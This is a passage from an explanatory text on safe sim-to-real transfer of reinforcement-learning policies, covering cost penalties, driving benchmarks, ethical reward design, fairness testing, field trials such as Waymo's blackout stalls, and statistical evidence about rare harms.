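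Even when both assumptions hold, the constraint limits only the average harm across the simulated corridors. Suppose a robot causes no bumps in nine corridors and an average of 0.9 per trip in the tenth, which has a wet floor. Its overall average is 0.09, just within a limit of 0.1. In a hospital whose floors are always wet, the same policy would cause nine times the permitted harm, even though it satisfied the constraint in simulation.

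### Penalising states where the simulators disagree

SPiDR, a method that As, Qu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SPiDR*, adds a warning signal to domain randomisation. At every training step, the program does the following:

1. It runs the policy's action in the current simulated world, as usual.
2. It runs the same action, from the same state, in n other versions of the simulator with different physical values.
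3. It measures how much the n predicted next states differ, by taking the variance of each component of the state and adding the variances together.
4. It multiplies the total by a chosen weight, λ, and adds the result to the cost.

If sᵢ is the next state that version i predicts, and sᵢ,ⱼ is its j-th component, the new cost is

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + \lambda \sum_{j} \mathrm{Var}(s_{1,j}, \ldots, s_{n,j})$$

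An ordinary constrained learning algorithm can then keep this larger cost under the original limit.

When the corridor robot moves slowly, versions of the simulator with different floors predict nearly the same next position, and the penalty is close to zero. When it brakes hard beside a patient, the predictions may be half a metre apart. The penalty for that uncertainty applies even if the robot touched nobody in the simulation, so the robot has an incentive to slow down earlier.

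SPiDR was tested on two real machines, a remote-controlled race car (five trials) and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot (ten trials). Policies trained with plain domain randomisation met their cost limits in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on both machines, while SPiDR's policies stayed within the limits. On the car, the SPiDR policy also did better at the task, because the domain randomisation policy often overshot its target. On the Go1, both methods lost about the same amount of task reward in the move from simulation to the real robot.

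These results are encouraging, but they come from few trials. The extra computation is also small. In three simulated tasks, eight versions of the simulator were enough to keep the cost within its limit, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

As and colleagues also prove that the policy will stay within its limit in the real environment if the penalty is at least as large as the harm the simulator's errors could add. But checking this condition takes real data, which the method is meant to do without. The penalty also depends on disagreement between versions of the simulator, so it doesn't account for a mistake they all share. If the floor is dry in every version, they will all predict the same short stop on a real floor that is wet.

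Later comparisons, all in simulation, are more mixed. Tangri and Calliess found that SPiDR stayed safe in three tasks, but they had to tune its penalty for each one. It also earned less reward than their own method, Dejavu, which tests each new policy on data from the one already in use. In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) tested SPiDR on a navigation task with a cost limit of 10 and measured an average cost of 11.2 in altered environments. Its agent sometimes avoided cost by stopping. In the hospital, a robot that stops whenever it is uncertain could be a hazard if it blocked the corridor.

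### Measuring the machine and using an intermediate site

A team can measure the brakes instead of guessing a range for them. In system identification, engineers give the real machine a known command, record its response and adjust the simulator until the simulated machine responds the same way. This assumes that the simulator's equations have the right form and that the machine won't change much afterwards. For example, a robot measured with an empty tray will take longer to stop with a full one. It therefore makes sense to centre each random range on the measured value and make it wide enough to cover wear, load and measurement error.

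A team can also add a stage between the simulator and deployment. In Sim-to-Lab-to-Real (2023), Hsu and colleagues first train a policy in an ordinary simulator and then refine it in a more realistic one before release. The added stage can also be a physical site. The hospital could build a mock corridor and start with padded dummies, then bring in staff who know when the robot is coming.

An intermediate test site helps only if it contains the conditions that cause harm. For instance, staff volunteers are alert and can step aside, so a perfect record with them is weak evidence that the system is safe around patients who can't.

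### From a simulator to a full-size van

Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) combined several of these remedies in *Sim2Real-AD*. They trained a driving policy in CARLA, a widely used simulator, and put it in control of an electric Ford van without any training on real roads. Part of the policy's reward came from a vision-language model, which relates images to descriptions in words and can recognise a dangerous scene. The vision-language model was not used to drive the van.

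The original policy received a perfect overhead map of its surroundings and produced steering and throttle commands for the simulated car. A real van has no such map, and it responds differently to the same commands. Huang and colleagues addressed each problem separately.

The observation bridge starts with an image from the van's front camera. A program labels each pixel as road, vehicle, pedestrian and so on, then projects the labels onto the ground to make a map in the format the policy takes as input. The projection assumes the ground is flat.

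With the action bridge, the policy chooses how sharply to turn and how fast to go, and conventional software works out the commands. For a path with curvature κ (1 divided by the radius of the turn), the steering angle is

$$\delta = \arctan(L\kappa)$$

where L is the distance between the front and rear axles. For a turn with a radius of 10 metres, the simulated car, whose axles are 2.875 metres apart, needs an angle of about 16 degrees. The van's axles are 3.67 metres apart, so it needs about 20 degrees. If it received the simulated car's command, it would follow a radius of nearly 13 metres and run wide. Huang and colleagues also spent about ten minutes measuring how the van responded to sudden changes in commanded speed, a simple use of the measuring approach described above.

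Because changing the inputs and outputs together had made training unstable, they retrained the policy in two stages, both in CARLA. It first practised the new actions for a million steps with the perfect map, then drove with the camera-made map for another half a million. They tested four set-ups on ten CARLA routes:

| Set-up | Map | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | Perfect | 0.57 | 0.20 |
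| Action bridge only | Perfect | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Both bridges, two-stage training | From the camera | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Direct transfer | From the camera | 0.20 | 0.20 |

"Direct transfer" is the original policy with the camera-made map and no other change. It drove only in CARLA, so 0.20 is an estimate of how badly an unadapted policy might do in the van.

Each added bridge lowered the success rate because it replaced something ideal with something a real van could use. The last two rows give the fairest comparison, since both policies had the camera-made map. The full system succeeded in 8 of 30 runs and the other policy in 6 of 30. That lead of 0.07 is too small to establish an improvement, and the full system had more collisions per route. The comparison also can't show which change helped. Huang and colleagues credit the two-stage training and write that they held the action interface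 fixed, but their table shows that only the full system used the action bridge.

The 120 trials with the van all took place on one day in December 2025. Two policies each attempted three tasks 20 times, with a safety driver on board and a top speed of 15 km/h. The main policy succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts at following another vehicle, 16 at passing a parked obstacle and 15 at a stop sign, where pedestrians were sometimes near the crossing. The second policy, whose reward used a simpler form of image judgment, succeeded in 14, 5 and 2 attempts, in the same order. At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened 4 times for the main policy and 16 times for the second.

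The trials show that the bridges work well enough for a simulator-trained policy to drive a real van on simple, quiet routes. They don't show how much the bridges help, because both policies used them. They also don't show that the policy drives better in the world than in CARLA, because the CARLA routes were longer and had dense traffic and traffic lights. The policy's success rate was between 0 and 0.10 in four other CARLA towns, where it hadn't trained.

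The results also suggest caution about choosing a policy by its simulated collisions. Before the bridges, the second policy had 0.10 collisions per route in CARLA, against 0.20 for the main one. The tasks differed, but a team choosing by collisions would have picked the policy that needed far more interventions on the road.

Some of the successful stops may be due more to the van's other safety software than to the policy. Huang and colleagues' published control program also brakes automatically when an obstacle comes within a set distance, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened. When they ran recordings from the stop-sign site through the main policy without moving the van, the speed it requested fell only from 32.4 to 30.0 km/h in frames with a detected hazard. They treat this as a check that the policy reacts, not as a measure of how well it drives.

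### Unfamiliar streets and imperfect control

Performance collapsed in unfamiliar CARLA towns, and the *Shift & Drift* benchmark (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well other driving programs cope with new places, on a larger scale but still in simulation. It runs five programs built for nuPlan, a simulator based on recordings from the United States and Singapore, in 1,182 scenarios from San Francisco and four German cities, without retraining them. Many of these scenarios have far more pedestrians and cyclists than usual.

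Drones recorded the new scenes from above. When a car does the recording, the data omits anyone hidden from its sensors, so a simulated car that takes a different path may drive through a space that only looks empty. This error makes a simulated driver look safer than it is, and aerial recordings remove most of it.

The table gives results from simulations in which all other road users follow their recorded movements (log replay). The overall score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. Progress is measured by comparing the distance covered with the distance the recorded human driver covered.

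| Program | How it works | Score in familiar places | Score in new places | New scenarios with no at-fault collision | Progress in new places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 89.3% | 83.3% |
| PDM-Closed | Hand-written rules | 92.8 | 48.1 | 89.3% | 50.2% |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation of human drivers | 89.9 | 37.5 | 78.9% | 48.7% |
| PLUTO | Imitation plus rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 89.0% | 39.1% |
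| PlanTF | Imitation of human drivers | 84.3 | 34.0 | 86.0% | 36.2% |

Four of the five programs scored within about four points of one another in familiar places, so the original test was almost no help in predicting which would perform best elsewhere. In Munich, Diffusion Planner's score fell to 21.5.

Canevaro and colleagues describe CaRL's decline as graceful, and its overall score supports that. But CaRL avoided collisions exactly as often as the rule-based program, and scored higher mainly because it kept moving. It still caused a collision in about one scenario in nine, a rate that would be unacceptable for a driver on a real street.

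The scores for new and familiar places are also on different scales. Canevaro and colleagues relaxed several limits for the new scenes, for example by lowering the minimum time to collision from one second to half a second. This was reasonable, because recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the original limits. But the relaxed limits allow closer calls in the scenes with the most pedestrians and cyclists. This is a form of reward gap, because the same near miss can count as a violation in one test and not in the other.

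A second part of the benchmark disturbs the car's steering and acceleration. In one version, the error at each moment is independent of the last. In the other, errors persist for about half a second, like a gust of crosswind. At the strongest setting in familiar places, Diffusion Planner's score fell from 89.9 to 63.4 with independent errors and to 52.9 with persistent ones. Judging by the published settings, the persistent errors were only about half as large at any given moment. They did more damage because successive errors tend to push the car in the same direction, while independent errors partly cancel out.

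CaRL scored 88.4 and 87.1 in the same two tests. This may be because it practiced recovering from its own mistakes during training, but it was the only reinforcement learning program in the comparison, so its reward or another part of its design could be responsible. Whatever the cause, a team can run a similar test by adding persistent errors to its own simulator and checking whether harm rises faster than the task score falls.

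### Why an ethical cost may transfer worse than task reward

Task reward depends mostly on ordinary moments, while harm is concentrated in a few unusual ones. If the corridor simulator is perfect on the 99% of steps when nobody is nearby and has a dynamics error of 50% on the other 1%, its average error is only 0.5%. Parcels will arrive almost exactly as predicted, but every bump happens in the 1% of steps where the simulator is badly wrong.

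An ethical cost also depends on detecting people. Huang and colleagues compared camera-made maps with perfect ones for 200 CARLA images. For each label, they divided the area where both maps assigned it by the area where either did, so a perfect match would score 1. Roads scored 0.35 and pedestrians less than 0.01, partly because people cover few pixels and partly because the bridge places them only approximately. A car that can follow a lane using a rough map of the road still can't keep a safe distance from people it can't locate.

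Small differences in distance also have more effect on harm than on travel time. In EthicAR's risk formula, a cyclist one unit of uncertainty closer than predicted can raise the collision score from 0.14 to 0.61 without changing the car's arrival time.

Training under a limit on harm adds to the problem because the agent often settles just below that limit, where any error that increases harm will push the policy over. Reward has no such threshold, and a 2% loss is usually tolerable.

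The closest measurement of this effect comes from Han and Feng, who used 64 altered simulations in place of a real deployment. In the navigation task, an agent has to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas, with a cost limit of 10. An agent trained without domain randomisation kept nearly all its reward, which went from 93.0 to 91.4, but its cost tripled from 9.7 to 29.6. With domain randomisation, reward rose from 61.2 to 83.2, but cost also rose, from 9.6 to 35.9. Both transfers would have looked successful if only reward had been measured.

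In a second task, however, where an automated car follows a human driver, the agent trained without randomisation lost about 40% of its reward while its cost rose by about 60%. Han and Feng's own method kept average cost within the limit in both tasks. Its agent begins cautiously, estimates from early experience what kind of environment it is in, and takes more risk as the estimate improves. This works only if the real environment resembles those in training.

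In the Go1 trials on real hardware, as in the navigation task, the reward alone would not have shown which policy was unsafe.

None of these studies compares an ethical cost with task reward on a real vehicle among people. To make that comparison, a team would need to record both measures in the simulator and on the road. It would also need to measure harm with something other than the vehicle's own sensors, such as roadside cameras, because a vehicle that fails to detect a pedestrian will log zero cost for passing too close to them.

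## Testing the agent among people and other agents who respond to it

People and other learning machines change their behavior in response to a robot, so a team can't close this part of the transition gap with one measurement. By contrast, a team can measure a floor's grip once and copy the result into the simulator, because the grip stays the same when the robot starts to brake later.

### Three ways to simulate a pedestrian

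Suppose a driverless car has stopped at a crossing without traffic lights and edges forward as a pedestrian approaches. The pedestrian might keep walking or stop. After several weeks of meeting such cars, the same person might step out without looking, having learned that the cars always give way.

In log replay, the simulated pedestrian repeats a recorded walk and doesn't react to the agent's car. If the car edges forward, the pedestrian may walk into its side, and the simulator counts a collision that most real people would have avoided. Log replay also hides harm, because a car that would intimidate real people into jumping back or giving up on crossing can get the same score as one that wouldn't. EthicAR almost certainly trained with recorded pedestrians.

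A behaviour model makes the simulated pedestrian respond to the car. It can be a hand-written rule, such as "stop if a moving car is within three metres", or a program trained on recordings of how people tend to react. With the hand-written rule, the car can learn that edging forward makes pedestrians stop. If 2% of real pedestrians don't stop, perhaps because they are looking at a phone or can't see the car, a policy with no conflicts in the simulator will have about 20 conflicts in every 1,000 such encounters on the street. A learned model might include the 2% who don't stop, but most of its recordings show people reacting to human drivers, so its predictions are least reliable where the agent drives differently from a person.

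In self-play, the other road users are learning agents too, usually copies or earlier versions of the agent. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents one such system, explains that self-play is attractive because the traffic improves along with the policy, so training gets harder without anyone designing harder situations. A simulated pedestrian who meets the car millions of times can also learn that the car always gives way.

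But agents that train only with one another can settle on habits that people don't share. Two copies might learn, for instance, that a short burst of speed means "you go first". *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because the resulting policies may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. It adds a reward for human-like driving, which comes from a large reference model. An older method adds a small amount of recorded human driving to the training, but *TerraZero* argues that this ties the agents to the recordings again.

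All three approaches leave out how people in a real neighbourhood change their behaviour over several weeks, which can matter more than any flaw in the car. Suppose 1 pedestrian in 100 steps out in front of the cars when they are new, and the cars fail to stop for 1 in every 1,000 who do. That makes one collision per 100,000 pedestrians. Once people have learned that the cars give way, half of them step out, and collisions rise to 50 per 100,000, even though the policy is the same and still fails for 1 in every 1,000 who step out.

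A team can look for this weakness before release by freezing the car's policy and training simulated pedestrians to cross in front of the car as fast as they can. If stepping out without looking saves them time, they will learn to do it, and the team can then count collisions again. The test shows what people could learn to exploit, but not how many will or how soon.

### Making ethical behaviour pay

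*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) describes a method called ethical embedding. In theory, it guarantees good behaviour from every learning agent in an environment if the designer controls all of their rewards.

The method is easiest to follow with one agent. The agent has an individual reward R₀ for its own task and two ethical rewards. The normative reward R_N is negative when the agent does something forbidden, and the evaluative reward R_E is positive when it does something praiseworthy. An ethical policy is one that earns as much of both ethical rewards as any policy can. The designer wants the agent to learn whichever ethical policy does the task best, and combines the rewards with a weight w:

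$$R = R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E)$$

Let V₀ be a policy's expected return on the task and Vₑ its expected ethical return. For the desired policy π* to beat a less ethical policy ρ, the weight must satisfy

$$w > \frac{V_0(\rho) - V_0(\pi^*)}{V_e(\pi^*) - V_e(\rho)}$$

For the corridor robot, which chooses between barging through and waiting, the threshold is (81.8 − 74.0)/0.3 = 26 points per bump, the same figure as before. A finite problem has a finite number of deterministic policies, so one of these ratios is the largest, and any weight above it makes every optimal policy ethical. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest weight that works, because too large a weight can make the agent neglect its task.

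A fixed penalty is enough here because the aim is to minimise the average number of bumps, not to reach a chosen figure such as 0.1. But the method also has the main drawback of ranking safety above everything else. For example, if waiting carried a one-in-a-million chance of a bump, ethical embedding would set the weight at about 74 million to keep the robot in the parcel room.

### The Ethical Gathering Game

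Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extend the method to several agents and test it in a two-agent game. The agents move around a grid of 12 squares, three of which grow apples. Each agent needs ten apples to survive. When both step onto the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. Either agent can put apples into a shared donation box or take them out.

An agent gains 1 point for gathering an apple, and loses 1 for giving one away and 1 for every step it spends below ten apples. The ethical rewards are −1 for taking from the box when it already has enough, and +0.7 for donating a surplus apple while the box has room. The designer finds the weight in three steps:

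1. Fix the other agent's policy at anything at all, and find this agent's best ethical policy by ranking the ethical reward above the individual one. Do the same for the other agent.
2. Fix the other agent at its ethical policy, and calculate the smallest weight that makes this agent's ethical policy optimal. Again, do this for both.
3. Give both agents the larger of the two weights.

When the box could hold five apples, the less efficient agent needed a weight of 2.6 and the more efficient one needed 1.6, so both received 2.6. The agents then trained for 60,000 episodes, and the researchers ran the trained agents 50 times for each box size. The table shows the average number of apples at the end.

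| Room in the box | Weight | Runs in which both survived | Less efficient agent | More efficient agent | Left in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ethical reward | 0 | 40% | 8.5 | 34.5 | 0 |
| 1 apple | 2.2 | 100% | 15.5 | 27.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 apples | 2.6 | 100% | 15.1 | 21.4 | 5.0 |
| 15 apples | 1.9 | 100% | 12.4 | 14.6 | 14.9 |

The ethical reward worked as intended, since the more efficient agent secured its own survival and then donated. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues also report that inequality between the agents fell as the box got bigger, from 0.28 with the smallest box to 0.08 with the largest, on an index where 0 is perfect equality. But most of that drop came from levelling down, as both agents had fewer apples with the largest box than with the smallest, and more than a third of all the apples lay unused in the largest box.

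### Which conditions hold among strangers

The guarantee depends on several conditions. Some are stated in the theorem, and others follow from the set-up:

| Condition | When the others are people | When the others are another company's machines |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers of states and actions are finite | Holds only as an approximation | Holds only as an approximation |
| The ethical reward is already correct and complete | People disagree about what deserves praise | Each company may define harm differently |
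| Every agent receives the ethical reward and learns to maximise it | Fails | Fails unless the other company trains on the same reward |
| Every agent has a policy that is best, ethically and then for its task, whatever the others do | Holds for some duties | Holds for some duties |
| It is enough for some of the agents to act | Holds for a rescue, but not for keeping an emergency exit clear | The same |

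The last condition is needed only for calculating the weight with the three steps above. A large enough weight exists without it.

Nurses don't receive the 0.7-point reward for stepping aside, so the guarantee that everyone will behave well no longer holds once people enter the corridor. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) makes the general point that other agents may not share one's ethical preferences, or consider ethics at all, and that one's own agent has to allow for this. A hospital or a city could fine companies for harm their machines cause, which would give those companies a reason to add a similar penalty in training, but it couldn't check that they had given the penalty enough weight.

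Part of the guarantee still holds if the robot's ethical policy is the best one whatever the others do, because the robot then has no reason to abandon it when they behave badly. "Never push anyone" may be a duty of this kind, but many everyday courtesies are not. For example, when a robot and a nurse meet head-on, the right side to pass on depends on which side the nurse chooses, so no policy is best with every nurse.

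Other people's behaviour can also make the weight too small. Suppose the nurses start keeping the robot waiting for an extra 50 steps. The patient trip then takes 80 steps and earns 44.8 points, and the weight needed to make waiting worthwhile rises from 26 to about 123. A robot with a weight of 30 would learn to barge through again if it continued training in that corridor.

In *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*, Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) relax some of the conditions but lose the formal guarantee. Their version of the game has five agents, which see only part of their surroundings, and more than 10⁶⁴ states. To find the weight, they train the agents with a value halfway along the range, check whether the ethical return is close to that of a reference policy, discard half the range and repeat.

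When four of the five agents were efficient, the whole group survived in 98% of runs with the ethical reward and 66% without it. When only two were efficient, it survived in 100% of runs with the reward and 10% without it. The agents in this final test used a different learning algorithm from the one in the search, which is some evidence that the method can work with other people's software, though all of them still maximised the reward the designer had set.

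The survival rate also does not show how the weakest agent fared. In the group with four efficient agents, the fifth averaged an individual return of −18.1, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents had learned to gather apples faster and left fewer for the others. The group passed the test because the check on the weight compares only total ethical returns.

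### When agents differ in power or need

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show that a reward for equality can provoke the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. One common method, inequity aversion, reduces an agent's reward when it has more or less than the others. For two agents, i and j, the adjusted reward is

$$\hat r_i = r_i - \alpha \max(e_j - e_i,\, 0) - \beta \max(e_i - e_j,\, 0)$$

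where r is the latest reward, e is a running total in which older rewards count for less, and α and β set the size of the penalties for being behind and ahead.

The researchers tested it in Harvest, a game in which ten agents pick apples that grow back only if enough remain nearby. An agent can also "zap" another out of the game for 25 steps. Five agents earned 0.5 points per apple and five earned 1.5. If an agent from each group picks ten apples, one has 5 points and the other 15. The formula penalises the poorer agent for the gap, although both behaved the same way.

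The poorer agents received such large penalties that they stopped moving, and the richer agents took the remaining apples. A related method, which rewards agents for keeping their total close to the group's average, led the poorer agents to zap the richer ones, since removing a rich agent narrows the gap.

Demir and colleagues' main correction is to measure each agent against its own range:

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

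where the minimum and maximum are the lowest and highest running totals the agent has had so far. They also let the designer give powerful agents a stronger social incentive, and have agents exchange information only with those they can see. With these changes, both groups cooperated, and the poorer agents no longer targeted the richer ones.

This formula suits differences in earning power better than differences in need. Suppose one patient has always waited between 0 and 10 minutes for medicine and another between 30 and 60. If they now wait 5 and 45 minutes, both are at the midpoint of their range, so the formula treats them as equally well served. Someone who has never had good service is scored as satisfied when the service matches the best they have had.

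Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, change the group's objective instead. Maximising total return can require extreme sacrifices from one agent, so they maximise the sum of the logarithms of the agents' returns, which is equivalent to maximising the product of the returns. This selects returns of 5 and 5 over 10 and 2, because the products are 25 and 20. It can still select unequal returns, such as 10 and 3 over 5 and 5, because 10 and 3 have a product of 30.

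They also calculate how much each player must care about the other for cooperation to be stable. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, T the payoff for cheating a cooperator and S the payoff for being cheated. If cheating pays, so that T is greater than R, the weight α on the other player's logarithm must be at least

$$\alpha = \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

With payoffs of 4, 3 and 1 for T, R and S, α is about 0.26. Each player needs at least this much concern for the other. A designer can build this concern into their own agent, but not into a rival company's agent or a pedestrian.

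### Searching for unfair episodes

Training for fairness doesn't show whether a finished policy is fair in every situation. Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, treat this as a search problem and look for the episodes in which a trained team shares its rewards most unevenly. Their measure is Jain's fairness index. For N agents with total rewards x₁ to x_N, it is

$$\text{JFI} = \frac{(x_1 + \cdots + x_N)^2}{N\,(x_1^2 + \cdots + x_N^2)}$$

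The index is 1 when all agents get the same reward. If two of three agents split the reward equally and the third gets nothing, it is 4/6, or 0.67. An episode counts as a fairness failure if its index is at or below a threshold, which was 0.67 in one game and 0.80 in two others.

FairTest begins with 7,500 random episodes and keeps 1,500 that look unfair or in which the agents were nearly indifferent between actions. It then creates variants, either by splicing together two episodes that pass through a similar situation or by returning to a moment in an episode, slightly changing the agents' positions and speeds, and letting the policy continue. FairTest keeps the most promising variants and repeats the process for three rounds of three generations each.

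Wang and Xie tested teams of three agents trained with the IQL and QMIX algorithms. They allowed FairTest and four other methods 18,000 episodes per run, and FairTest found 221% more failures on average than the best of the other four.

The comparison probably makes FairTest look better than it is. In each of three rounds, FairTest retains 1,500 episodes and runs three generations of 1,500 variants, which already adds up to the budget of 18,000 episodes. The budget therefore seems to omit the 22,500 random episodes from which FairTest selects the ones it retains. In the foraging game, FairTest even reported more failures than the budget had episodes. The last column below shows how many failures the best competitor would have found with 40,500 episodes if its failures had increased in proportion.

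| Game and training algorithm | FairTest | Best competitor | Best competitor, scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covering landmarks, IQL | 1,127 | 546 | 1,229 |
| Covering landmarks, QMIX | 1,055 | 736 | 1,656 |
| Foraging, IQL | 20,592 | 6,576 | 14,795 |
| Foraging, QMIX | 19,403 | 6,369 | 14,331 |
| Predators and prey, IQL | 4,523 | 883 | 1,988 |
| Predators and prey, QMIX | 1,931 | 433 | 975 |

After this rough correction, FairTest still has a clear lead in four of the six cases. Its selection step is also easy, because the program that predicts whether an episode is fair receives each agent's total reward, which is enough to calculate the index.

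The larger limitation for an agent that will work around people is that the index compares only the agents with one another. Three delivery robots could share their work equally while every delay fell on the same ward. A hospital could use the same kind of search with each patient's waiting time in place of the robots' rewards, but it would also have to check how long the waits are, because the index is 1 even when everybody waits an hour.

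### From games to a highway

Some learned policies for many vehicles have been tested in real traffic. In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) calls this the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic. The cars were meant to damp stop-and-go waves, in which one driver's braking spreads backwards through the traffic and wastes fuel.

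*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller that learned from recorded journeys on the same highway and received information about traffic further ahead. In simulation, it cut fuel use by more than 15% when the waves were large. Recorded traffic suits this task better than it suits a pedestrian crossing, because drivers react much less to the car behind them than pedestrians do to a car edging forward. Although 100 cars took part, the learning was simpler than in the Gathering Game. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee and Bayen, 2024) describes scaling up single-agent algorithms, which train one car's policy at a time.

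The road test had safeguards that a simulator doesn't need. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the researchers planned it for several months and used level 2 automation, which requires a human driver to supervise the car throughout. The test ran for five mornings on a stretch of road with almost 300 cameras on poles, so the researchers didn't have to rely on the cars' own sensors. The automated cars were expected to make up only 1–3% of the traffic.

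BrainAI Pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' own account, gives energy savings of 15–20% around the controlled cars, not across the whole highway. This is close to the simulated figure. Not every controlled car used a learned policy, and *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that one car with a hand-designed controller also damped a traffic wave. The test still shows that policies from a simulator can be useful among thousands of people who react to them. Five mornings are too few to show how regular commuters would adapt, for example by cutting into the gaps that a smoothly driven car leaves.

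Gigaflow, a self-play system that a team at Apple published in 2025, took on the whole driving task, but in simulation. Its agents drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents (collisions or leaving the road), according to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026). A person driving 15,000 km a year would need 200 years to cover 3 million.

The figure comes from a self-play evaluation, in which the other road users ran the same policy. It is strong evidence that copies of Gigaflow can avoid one another, but much weaker evidence that Gigaflow can avoid people. *SHRED* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists moved by the same equations as its cars. Those equations describe a vehicle that steers as it rolls, so a simulated pedestrian presumably couldn't turn on the spot or step sideways. *SHRED* gives each type of road user its own way of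 moving. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* adapted Gigaflow's approach with the aim of driving in the city of Tartu, but its models performed worse than the original.

### When every car hesitates at once

A power cut in San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025 affected 130,000 customers at one point, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and put out traffic lights across a third of the city. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars stopped where they were or pulled over with their hazard lights on. Some blocked junctions, and the company suspended its service until Sunday evening.

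Waymo reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request a confirmation check before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but the outage caused a spike in requests and then a backlog. Waymo accepts that slow responses added to congestion in some cases. According to Smart Cities Dive, the company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves.

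Asking for help when unsure is sensible for one car. Fortune (2025) reports that autonomous vehicles generally stop when they are unsure, and that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, was concerned by the scale of the disruption. The harm came from many cars being unsure at the same time and depending on the same source of help.

Some invented numbers show how abruptly this can happen. Suppose a fleet of 300 cars has staff who can answer 60 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every ten hours, which makes 30 requests an hour, and the staff keep up easily. In a power cut, each car asks after every half hour of driving. If W is the average wait in hours, the queue settles when

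$$\frac{300}{0.5 + W} = 60$$

which gives a wait of four and a half hours. At any moment, 270 of the 300 cars are standing still. With ten cars, the same power cut would produce at most 20 requests an hour and hardly any delay. Neither a small trial during a power cut nor a large trial on a normal day would have revealed the problem.

Averages can also hide the harm from many cars stalling at once. If each of 300 cars stalls 1% of the time, three are stalled on average, whether they stall independently or all together. Independent stalls are a nuisance, but 300 cars stalling at once can block a city's junctions to buses and ambulances. A test that scores one car at a time would miss this harm too, because a stationary car has no collisions and breaks few of the rules a simulator usually checks.

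The count of 7,000 crossings has a similar weakness, because it doesn't show how many cars waited or for how long. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argued that Waymo should disclose much more about this and other incidents.

Waymo responded to the failure with a fleet-wide update that gives its cars more information about regional power cuts. To catch such failures in advance, a team would have to simulate the whole fleet and its remote staff, let one event affect every car, and add cars until something fails. The simulated events should include mobile network outages, wrong maps and faulty software updates, since these could also make every car hesitate at once.

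## Gathering enough evidence about rare harm before release

The corridor robot could make 100 trips in a real hospital without hurting anyone and still be dangerous. A robot that injures a patient on one trip in 200, on average, has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 trips without an injury. The rarer the harm, the more harm-free trips a team needs before it has good evidence that the robot is safe. For the worst harms, a team may need more trips than it could run before release.

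### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the chance of harm on each trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$$

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

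Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean trips, the robot's injury rate could still be as high as 3%.

Even if EthicAR had no collisions in its 75 test scenarios, the upper bound on its collision rate would be 3/75, or one in 25 scenarios. Lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take 30,000 scenarios without a collision.

The 30,000 scenarios would all have to be different. Running the same 75 a thousand times adds very little evidence, because a car that handles a junction well once will probably do so again. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use, and the policy has to stay the same throughout. If a team retrains a robot after 90 of 100 clean trips, only the last ten are evidence about the new policy.

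When harm occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes a larger number. The last column of the table applies these numbers to the death rate on American roads.

| Harmful events observed | 95% upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 711 million |

### Hundreds of millions of miles

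The first row comes from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a well-known study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. At the time, the human rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars would need 12 years of nonstop driving to do this, according to Gardner Web's *Years of Testing Needed to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles*, while 10,000 cars could do it in about six weeks.

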